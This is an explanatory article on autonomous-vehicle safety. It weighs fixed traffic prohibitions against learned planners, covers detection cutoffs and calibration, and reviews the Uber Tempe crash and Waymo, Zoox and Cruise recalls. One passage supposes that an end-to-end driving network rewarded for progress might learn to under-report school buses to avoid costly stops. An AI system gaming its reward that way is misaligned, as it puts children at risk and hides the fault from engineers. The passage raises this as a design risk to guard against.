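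Torc, the truck company whose research planner assigns a penalty to most violations, describes a stricter arrangement for the product it plans to launch in 2027. It trains separate modules for perception, prediction and planning together, then adds hand-written rules and an arbitration step to keep the learned software from violating "the basic rules of driving". Torc doesn't list those rules or say which one takes priority when two conflict.

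Turing, a Japanese startup, relies much more on end-to-end learning. At the same event, its chief technology officer, Yu Yamaguchi, described a test minivan in which a single model handles everything from processing images from seven cameras to controlling the vehicle. The model also learns to infer what the cameras can't see, so that it drives cautiously where a pedestrian might step out from a blind spot. The report doesn't mention a separate override or give figures on how often the minivan breaks a traffic rule.

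Turing seems to be in the minority. A PwC consultant at the event said that most developers now use hybrids, with rules for the safety constraints and end-to-end learning for judging the situation. But some well-funded companies are developing end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Wayve alone has raised $2.8 billion.

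### Are hand-written rules too brittle?

Developers who rely on end-to-end learning reply that hand-written rules are brittle and conflict with one another. Their competitors concede much of this. Torc recalls that earlier vehicles with hand-written planning could get stuck because of a misplaced traffic cone or worn lane markings. Waymo writes that it prefers to let data determine what matters, instead of "brittle human priors". Urmson gives the example of changing lanes into a small gap on a motorway. If the driver behind the gap slows slightly, that may be an invitation to move over or may mean nothing, and no simple set of logical statements covers every case.

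Adding rules also creates more possible conflicts. The roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for Massachusetts or Singapore form 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict in some situation. Engineers can't test them all by hand, and Torc admits that writing rules is slow, manual work.

Rules can conflict, and applying them can take judgement. This is a strong argument against writing all of a car's driving as rules, which hardly anybody still proposes, but a weaker one against adding a short list of prohibitions to a learned driving system. Ten rules make only 45 pairs, and engineers can check each pair for conflicts. Stopping at a red light also takes far less judgement than merging into a small gap.

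Urmson doubts that developers can do without such rules. He expects that a network that imitates people will roll through stop signs, and that its developers will add code to make it stop, then add one patch after another until nobody can maintain the result. He predicts that no system sold as "end-to-end" will be so in practice. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Both men have a product to defend, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. Axios also thinks that rapid progress in AI could still open a faster route.

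Published intervention rates would help to settle the matter, but Aurora, Waymo, Mobileye and Torc don't say in these posts how often their fixed rules change what the vehicle does, or how often the change is wrong. Pek and Althoff published such figures, which offer some support to each side. Missing right-of-way rules caused 33 of the 54 unjustified interventions, which is the kind of brittleness that end-to-end developers complain about. But the worst unjustified intervention would have slowed the car for less than two seconds, and in the staged experiments the same override kept a deliberately reckless planner from hitting anything.

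## What can a fixed rule do when the car is unsure whether it applies?

Before an override can apply the rule "If the line is solid, never cross it," the software has to decide whether the line is solid. The camera supplies only a probability, such as 0.97 or 0.02, so an engineer has to choose a cutoff above which the car treats the line as solid.

In a missed trigger, the rule applies but the car doesn't recognise that it does. In a false trigger, the car obeys a rule that doesn't apply. Lowering the cutoff produces fewer missed triggers and more false ones.

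### Two missed buses and 4,990 needless stops

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis has a million encounters with large vehicles, and 2,000 of these are school buses with active signals. A detector that recognises 99.9 percent of those buses misses two. If it also mistakes 0.5 percent of the other 998,000 vehicles for active school buses, the cars make 4,990 needless stops. Engineers could choose a more sensitive setting:

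| | Standard setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Active school buses detected | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Other vehicles mistaken for one | 0.5% | 5% |
| Missed buses | 2 | 0.2 on average |
| Needless stops | 4,990 | 49,900 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 29% | 4% |

The sensitive setting prevents 1.8 misses and adds 44,910 needless stops, or nearly 25,000 for each bus that the cars no longer pass illegally.

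Active school buses are so rare that most alarms are false, even at the standard setting. If the car relied only on the alarm and stopped only when an active bus was more likely than not, it would never stop for a school bus.

### What a needless stop can cost

If each needless stop lasted ten seconds, 25,000 of them would waste about 70 hours. Many people would accept that delay to keep a robotaxi from driving past children getting off a bus. But braking for no good reason, known as phantom braking, can also get the car hit from behind.

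The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration spent nearly two years investigating hard braking by the robotaxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The agency counted 7,632 reports of hard braking and 10 crashes, four of them with injuries. Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis and updated their software, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. The recall notice lists several causes of the unexpected braking. For example, the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, or react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to that vehicle or cyclist.

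Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had a similar problem. In one situation, the software wrongly predicted that a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind would hit the car, and it braked hard, which made that crash more likely. In another, the car braked too hard just after the light turned green because a cyclist was in or near the crosswalk alongside. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that two motorcyclists were hurt in rear-end collisions. Zoox recalled 258 driving systems.

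The Cruise figures come to one crash for every 763 reports. At that rate, the standard school bus detector would cause about 7 crashes per million encounters and the sensitive one about 65. These estimates are very rough because the reports may include justified braking, and a car that notices a bus far ahead can stop gently. Most missed buses wouldn't lead to a crash either, but if one did, the victim could well be a child.

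### Uber's one-second delay

Worry about false alarms contributed to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did.

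The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 108 metres away, nearly four times the distance it needed to stop under the hardest braking Uber allowed. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "other" and "vehicle" several times. It then classified her as a bicycle, as "other" again, and finally as a bicycle.

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history it used to predict where she was going, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

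By then the car had to brake harder than Uber's limit for ordinary driving, so the software treated this as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked whether the hazard was real or the human operator took over. The company told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show.

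By the end of the one-second delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash. The software was designed to respond in that situation by slowing the car gradually and sounding an alert, not by braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut that to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

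Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as it allows even if a crash is unavoidable. The NTSB also criticised the company's supervision of its operators and its safety culture, so the delay was one of several causes. But the software had been detecting an object for more than five seconds, and it could have calculated that the object was moving across the road without first classifying it as a vehicle or a bicycle.

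### How low should the cutoff be?

Engineers can give serious prohibitions a lower cutoff. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive one from the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one miss, which they call λ. Suppose a detection has a probability p of being real. Acting on it produces 1 − p false alarms on average. Ignoring it produces p misses, each as bad as λ false alarms. The car should therefore act when 1 − p ≤ λp, or

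p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

A designer who would accept 20 needless waits to avoid crossing one solid line on an empty road would set the cutoff at 4.8 percent. One who would accept 1,000 needless stops to avoid passing one school bus would set it at 0.1 percent. To justify the sensitive setting in the table, which results in nearly 25,000 stops per bus, the designer would need a cutoff of about 0.004 percent.

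The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate near the cutoff, and bad weather can make them wrong. With λ at 10, the cutoff is 9.1 percent. But in fog, about 17 percent of the detections given probabilities near that cutoff were real. The software's estimates were roughly half the true rate, so it would have discarded objects it should have kept.

Taylor and colleagues also show that keeping misses down at night produces many false alarms. They set a camera detector's cutoff using clear daytime images, aiming to miss no more than 20 percent of objects. At night it missed 28 to 36 percent. Lower cutoffs brought the misses back to 20 percent, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can't brake for every one of these, so it would need other sensors or several consecutive images to filter them out.

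Some objects go undetected at any cutoff. Even with the cutoff close to zero, the detector missed between 11 and 18 percent of objects. These misses don't appear in the car's log, whereas somebody usually notices a needless stop.

### Well-calibrated and nearly blind

Calibration often fails in unfamiliar conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, explains that this is hard to fix because the usual corrections need labelled examples from the new conditions. An engineer who has only clear-weather examples can make the confidence scores accurate in clear weather, but can't tell whether they will stay accurate in snow.

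In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images alone and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One measure was the average gap between a detector's confidence and how often it was right. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the gap grew from 44 percentage points in clear weather to 58 at night. For three detectors from the YOLO family, it was about 1.4 points at night, slightly smaller than by day.

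The YOLO detectors had good overall calibration scores, but they found only 49 to 57 percent of buses in clear weather and 9 to 17 percent at night. Calibration covers only the objects a detector reports, so missed buses don't lower the score. The score is also an average over all detections, and the night images contained 2,000 cars but only 57 buses. With so few buses the percentages are imprecise, and a company would train its detectors on night images too. Even so, a good overall calibration score doesn't show that a car will recognise a school bus.

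Combining the predictions of several networks doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that 3D object detectors were overconfident, and so were ensembles of them. Correcting their confidence scores afterwards reduced the overconfidence.

Calibration errors also affect safety filters. A filter can widen its margin around an obstacle when the perception system is less certain. But as *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns, the margin will be too small if the system underestimates its uncertainty in an unfamiliar scene.

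### Safe in every state the car can't rule out

A car can keep a set of possible states and take only actions that are safe in all of them, instead of acting on its best guess. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues apply this idea to the RSS distance rules in *PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety, 2020). RSS assumes the car knows the exact speeds and positions of other vehicles. PURSS replaces each exact value with a range that contains the true one at a chosen level of confidence.

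In their example, the car measures the speed of the vehicle in front as 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. At 68 percent confidence, the true speed is between 29 and 31 m/s, and at 95 percent it is between 28 and 32 m/s. A slower front vehicle needs less room to stop, so the car behind has to assume the bottom of the range. If the front vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 metres from 30 m/s but 49 metres from 28 m/s, so the car has to leave about 7 metres more than the measured speed would require. If designers want a one in a billion chance that the vehicle is slower than assumed, and the errors are normally distributed, the car has to assume 24 m/s and leave about 20 metres more than the measured speed would require.

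Designers can set different acceptable error rates for different questions. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki allows an error rate of one in a billion on whether anything is blocking the lane, but one in 10,000 on whether it is a vehicle or a stationary object. If the car can't identify the object, it assumes an unknown obstruction and does whatever would be safe in both cases. This would have suited the car in Tempe, which kept reclassifying what was in front of it.

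A misreading in this framework is dangerous only if it permits an action that the correct reading would forbid. If the car mistakes an active school bus for a stopped fire engine but stops anyway, the error does no harm. The error is dangerous if the car takes the bus for a parked lorry and passes it.

The car still needs a cutoff for when a state is unlikely enough to leave out of the set, however. "School bus with its stop arm out" drops out when its probability falls below that level. Czarnecki also concedes that engineers couldn't yet show machine learning was reliable enough for collision avoidance at such levels. By the rule of three, confirming an error rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion independent readings without an error.

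*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects to putting probability distributions into the RSS formulas, because that could lose much of the benefit of a provable rule. PURSS uses ranges instead, so the proof still works for every state in the range, but the guarantee depends on the true state being in that range. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) set an explicit limit on the probability that the car needs a larger safe distance than it keeps.

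Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can produce sets that contain the right answer at least, say, 95 percent of the time. This guarantee assumes the new scenes resemble those used for calibration. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) adapts the method to changed conditions without new labels. In tests on standard image collections, the adapted method recovered some of the lost coverage but made the sets larger. Larger sets leave the car fewer permitted actions, and eventually none.

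Knowledge of how roads work can shrink the sets again. Manas and colleagues describe a method that removes combinations of road user type, location and action that make no sense. The method made the sets up to 80 percent smaller without losing the guaranteed coverage.

Acting on the worst plausible state needn't slow the car much. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a network to estimate which true situations could have produced a given camera reading, such as a distance to the car in front. The cruise control then acted on the riskiest of them. The corrected system kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios in which the original had failed. The researchers think the other 12 may have failed because the true situation lay outside the estimated range. The corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average.

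### Holding on to the rule

A car that has seen a stop arm can keep applying the rule until it detects that the arm has folded back. If a lorry blocks the view, the car keeps waiting, because a blocked view isn't evidence that the arm has moved. The Uber software did the opposite when it discarded its earlier data each time it changed the pedestrian's label.

This makes false triggers last longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which a tracking program reported an object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds when nothing was there. If a rule stays in force until the car clearly sees the object move off or fold its arm, a phantom object can hold the car indefinitely because it will never do either. Engineers need another way to end the rule, such as several seconds in which lidar and cameras both have a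 clear view of empty road.

A map can help a car apply rules tied to a fixed place, but it can't show that a school bus has just extended its stop arm. Uber's maps included lane markings, signs and traffic signals. Suppose the camera misreads one solid line in 1,000 as broken, and the map makes the same mistake equally often. If the car crosses only when both show a broken line, it will cross one solid line in a million, provided that the errors are independent. If each also shows one broken line in 1,000 as solid, the car will refuse to cross about two broken lines in 1,000. The errors may not be independent, because after roadworks the map may be out of date in the same place where half-removed paint makes the camera misread the line.

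### Looking again, or asking somebody

The car can often slow down and take more readings before it has to decide. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 50 metres from a vehicle that may be an active school bus. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it is still 26 metres away and can stop in 12 metres by braking harder, at 4 m/s². At ten readings a second, it has taken 20 more readings in that time. If the vehicle turns out to be a delivery lorry, the car has lost only a few seconds.

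Besides the planner that slows down for a vehicle that may not exist, Tas built one that is rewarded for gathering information. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) calculates how a robot's safety margin improves as it collects more observations, allowing for the chance that each one misses a danger. If each look has a 90 percent chance of revealing the stop arm, three independent looks will all miss it only one time in 1,000. But images with the same glare in the lens aren't independent, so moving the car slightly may help more than waiting.

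*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes that a car should take uncertainty into account only when resolving it would change the plan. For example, if the oncoming lane is full, a car behind a stopped van doesn't need to determine whether the centre line is solid, because it has to wait either way.

When another look doesn't help, the car can ask a remote human. But if that person can override the rule, their mistakes can weaken it. With the standard school bus detector, the cars would refer 6,988 alarms per million encounters, of which 1,998 would be real. If people wrongly dismiss one real alarm in 100, they will send cars past about 20 active school buses, ten times as many as the detector missed. A remote assistant in Austin made this kind of mistake when they gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. A company could require two people to agree before a car passes, or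 let the assistant confirm a stop but not cancel one, though either policy would leave more cars waiting behind delivery lorries.

### May the car be in a hurry?

A supporter of fixed prohibitions can accept all of this and still defend the narrower claim that once the car is confident enough that a rule applies, it must obey the rule regardless of convenience. For example, if the probability of an active school bus is above the cutoff, the car stops, however late its passenger is.

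An obvious objection is that convenience already helped set the cutoff. The value of λ depends on how bad a needless stop is, which includes the time it wastes. In any single scene, nobody could tell a fixed rule with a 2 percent cutoff from a planner that weighs risk against convenience and happens to arrive at the same threshold.

A threshold that accounts for delay can rise as the wait gets longer, but a fixed cutoff stays the same. The designer of the fixed rule considered inconvenience once, for the average trip, and the car doesn't consider it again. Criminal courts work in a similar way. The harm of letting guilty people go free presumably has some influence on how much proof is required for a conviction, but a judge can't lower that standard to finish a trial sooner.

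A car may also use the length of a wait as evidence of whether the rule applies. A van that has stood still for eight minutes is more likely to fall under the German exception for stopped vehicles than one that stopped eight seconds ago. The car can take this into account without weighing the delay against the rule.

But a long wait can also make the car more likely to cross a solid line by mistake. Suppose each new look at the line has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading it as broken, and a single such reading is enough to let the car cross. After 100 independent looks, the chance of at least one misreading is about 10 percent. Engineers can prevent this by combining all the readings into one estimate, so that one misreading can't override the other 99.

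The distinction is harder to maintain in a learned driving system. If engineers train a single network end to end and reward it for making progress, it may learn to report fewer school buses, since every needless stop lowers its score. Its confidence that a bus is present then partly reflects the penalty for stopping. Engineers can reduce this risk by training the school bus detector separately, on labelled images alone. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives a related reason for keeping such readings explicit. When a truck fails to move off at a green light, engineers can check whether it misread the light or read it correctly and made a bad decision. They can also test the reading of the light without trying every combination of surrounding traffic.

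Crash risk doesn't fall clearly on either side of the distinction. If a motorcyclist is close behind and the school bus alarm has a 4 percent chance of being real, the danger to the motorcyclist is more than an inconvenience. The car can take that danger into account by braking early and gently. If only hard braking would stop the car in time, someone must have decided in advance whether a possible school bus takes priority over a motorcyclist who is certainly there.

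Engineers can test whether convenience affects the car's decision by replaying the same sensor recording in a simulator and changing only how late the passenger is or how much a delay costs. If the car stops for the bus in one run and passes it in another, convenience is affecting whether it obeys the rule.

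## What do recalls and investigations show about forbidden actions on the road?

Outsiders who want to know whether convenience affects a robotaxi's decisions mostly have to rely on recall filings, because they can't replay the company's recordings to test it. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, US law requires it to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a report on the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For a self-driving car, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing. NHTSA also publishes letters in which it questions the companies.

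### A robotaxi that stopped and then drove on

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the robotaxi stopped. It then swung right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across its front, near children who were getting off, and drove down its whole left side past the stop arm.

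Waymo gave its explanation in December, when it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature that keeps its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then start moving to get out of the way while the bus's stop arm was still out.

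The feature predated the problem, which began only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and this change made the cars break a rule about school buses. Testing the release with stopped buses might have caught the problem, but only if the tests had included a case where the software classified the car as impeding the bus.

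Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The new software no longer prioritises "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for the bus.

Waymo's filing shows that another goal overrode the school bus rule, but not whether anyone had assigned a weight to either. The planner may have given the school bus rule too little weight, but several other designs would produce the same behaviour. A planner with strictly ranked rules would do so if it ranked "don't impede priority vehicles" above "stay stopped for a school bus". So would a planner with a hard constraint against blocking priority vehicles and no exception for stopped buses. A learned driver could also have picked up the behaviour in training.

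Whichever design it was, a hard constraint against passing the bus would very probably have prevented these incidents, which makes them the best case in this section for a fixed rule. The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so the software had presumably detected the signals. A final check that rejects every trajectory past a bus with active signals would have stopped the cars, whatever the new software predicted. However, a car that really was blocking an ambulance would then have to stay there or move aside without passing the bus.

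### A wrong answer from Michigan

The problem continued after the correction. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one later incident. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

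An empty Waymo car coming toward the bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the next lane before the assistant answered "No" and the Waymo car drove past the bus. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hit.

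The November correction could hardly have helped here. According to the safety board, the car left after a human assistant wrongly told it that the rule didn't apply, rather than after its software determined that it was in somebody's way. A hard constraint would also have failed if the assistant's answer could switch it off.

If the assistant had only been able to confirm a stop, the car would have waited until its own sensors showed the arms folded back. But the software was evidently uncertain about the bus, since it requested help, and the safety board doesn't give the probability it had assigned. If the probability required for stopping had been set too high, the car would have gone without consulting anyone.

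About six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the car or the assistant could decide to proceed even though a bus had stopped. The safety board was still investigating when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. It was also looking at other incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

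### Why did most of the incidents come after the fix?

By then, the Austin school district had been complaining for weeks. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district documented 19 violations and reported that they continued after Waymo's updates, with five in November and another on 1 December. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company to ask whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

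In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating what caused these later incidents.

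The fault may have survived in some situations that Waymo hadn't tested. Alternatively, the correction may have worked as Waymo intended, and the later incidents may have had different causes, like the wrong answer in Austin. Waymo's dates give some support to the second explanation. The last citation Waymo attributes to the original fault is from 14 November 2025, so it presumably attributed the Austin incident of 1 December to another cause, or received no citation for it.

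The fact that most incidents came after the fix also doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The faulty software was on the road for about two months, and the period after the fix was probably much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 25 in the 24 school weeks after it. Then 56 percent came after the fix, even though the weekly number fell from 2.5 to about 1. That would still be a poor result, because the fix was supposed to make the cars stay stopped.

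It is hard to do better than invented numbers, because the published counts measure different things:

| Who counted | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 | Citations it attributes to the original fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 | Violations the district documented in the 2025/26 school year |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 | Violations the schools recorded |
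| NHTSA | "A large number" | Reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025 |

The rows can't be added together, since one drive past a bus may appear in three of them. Citations also cover only violations that somebody saw and ticketed. Waymo found the first case it traced to the fault through its own monitoring, and that case never led to a citation.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is decent evidence that something improved in the spring, though schools were closed for part of the period since March.

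### How often do people pass school buses?

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company left those rates out of its filing. The Austin incident gives some indication of how human drivers behave. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers, and four of those drivers passed it while the Waymo car was stopped.

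This isn't a rate, because the safety board looked at that bus stop after a robotaxi had gone past and didn't count the drivers who waited. The bus had cameras on its stop arms, so a school district could make a fair comparison from its own recordings. It would have to leave out drivers who had no choice, such as the one behind the Waymo, who passed the bus only after the Waymo had moved.

Citations per mile are also a poor basis for comparison, because most miles involve no school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, or roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which it received the 12 citations. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but a company could halve that rate just by adding enough night driving to double its total mileage.

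The important figure is how often a car passes a stopped school bus when it meets one. Suppose Waymo's cars in Austin met 2,000 stopped school buses while the district was counting. Nineteen violations would then be a rate of about 1 percent, which is terrible for a rule that protects children. If they met 20,000, the rate would be about 0.1 percent, which could well be better than that of human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle in its December 2025 letter.

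Waymo publicly defends its cars by comparing crashes instead. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure would be almost the same whether the cars passed one stopped school bus in 100 or one in 10,000, because a car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of it.

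Waymo made a similar argument after one of its cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Education Week (2026), the company said its peer-reviewed model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, faster than its car did. NHTSA is asking, among other things, how the car is meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times and whether it keeps to the speed limit there. Waymo's claim about the impact speed could be correct even if its car drives too fast near schools.

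### Cones on the freeway

Waymo named a single cause in the school bus recall, but not in its June 2026 construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Waymo kept that wording when it amended the filing in July.

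The recall covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo says that these cars didn't recognise the signs. A hard constraint against entering a closed ramp would not have stopped them, because the software hadn't identified the ramp as closed. But the closures were planned in advance, so somebody could have entered them in the map, and a constraint based on the map would not have depended on the cars recognising the signs.

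Seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or may have recognised the cones and crossed them to get further from another hazard. In the first case, a hard constraint would again have been useless. In the second, a ban on crossing the cones would have kept the car in its lane, where it would have had to brake instead.

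That could be the wrong choice if the hazard was about to cause a crash, but seven such emergencies in one area on one day seem unlikely. Waymo's wording is equally consistent with a planner that ranks even tiny reductions in collision risk above every other rule and with one that has a badly chosen penalty.

A ban on entering construction zones also doesn't cover what a car should do once it is inside one. The filing describes cars that kept driving "at speed", and stopping abruptly among construction vehicles isn't obviously better. The remedy therefore had two parts, one to keep cars out of the zones and another to detect when a car is already inside. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, according to a copy of the agency's recall entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

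It did not prevent more incidents with closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that there were eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country and issued another recall, this time for all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

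Waymo's record of few serious crashes doesn't show whether California was right, because its published comparison covers only surface streets. Eleven incidents without a collision are too few to show it either. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a true collision rate as high as about one in four incidents.

For now, the remedy is itself a fixed prohibition. The cars may not use freeways, however much time a passenger would save. The ban works because a car's map reliably shows where the freeways are, whereas the car may fail to recognise a row of cones. But the ban also prevents all the freeway trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

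### A pole with a low damage score

Waymo's June 2024 recall contains the clearest sign of a numerical score in any of these filings. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. The company recalled the software and maps on 672 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

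- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system had given the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car brakes for a pole but not for a plastic bag. If so, the car had detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it.

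The other cause was the road edge missing from the map. "Hard" may refer to a physical edge such as a kerb rather than a hard constraint in the planner. Either way, Waymo's list implies that the car would have stayed clear of the pole if the map had included that edge, even with the low score. The company corrected both problems with software that responds better to poles and a map that includes the missing edges.

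So a hard constraint would have prevented this crash, and the car apparently could use one, but somebody had to draw it in the right place. A ban on touching anything the sensors detect would also have prevented the crash, but the car would then stop for every drifting leaf. A sensible ban has to exempt harmless objects, so it depends on something very like the damage score that was wrong here.

### Sixty-two unnecessary crossings

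Zoox's December 2025 recall comes closest to the solid-line problem. On 26 August 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a while in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its records and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, about one every 39 hours. None led to a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles.

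One of the three kinds of cause Zoox lists is "mislabeled double parked vehicles". If this means that the software misclassified cars waiting at a junction as parked, a hard constraint with an exception for parked vehicles wouldn't have stopped the robotaxi from going around them, because the software would have applied the exception. A constraint with no exceptions would have, but it would also leave the car stuck behind double-parked delivery vans.

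Another cause was unexpected route changes. A car whose route changes just before a turn may cut across a line to reach the correct lane. A hard constraint against this would have worked well, with almost no downside, because a car that misses its turn can take the next one.

The last cause was poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. A car that has entered a junction and finds the far side full can stay in the way or move over a line, and either choice breaks a rule. A ban on crossing the line would have left the car blocking the junction. The better remedy is for the car to wait to enter until there is room on the far side.

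The timing of a ban also matters. Zoox considered a crossing most dangerous when the vehicle stopped in front of the oncoming lane. A check that brakes the car halfway through a wide turn would cause that hazard, so the check has to reject the turn before the car begins it.

Zoox's count of 62 includes only crossings it judged unnecessary. Zoox doesn't say how many necessary ones there were or how many junctions the vehicles passed through. The count combines partial and full crossings, and the filing doesn't distinguish solid lines from broken ones, so some of the 62 may have been legal.

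Zoox also needed more than one software update to fix the three causes, installing one on 7 November that dealt with some of them and another on 19 December. One change might have been enough if the problem had been a single penalty set too low.

### Hand signals

On the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall because its cars didn't reliably stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. Waymo describes the two recalls as improving how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and "intersections with manual traffic control", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It had corrected the hand-signal problem with a software update before it filed.

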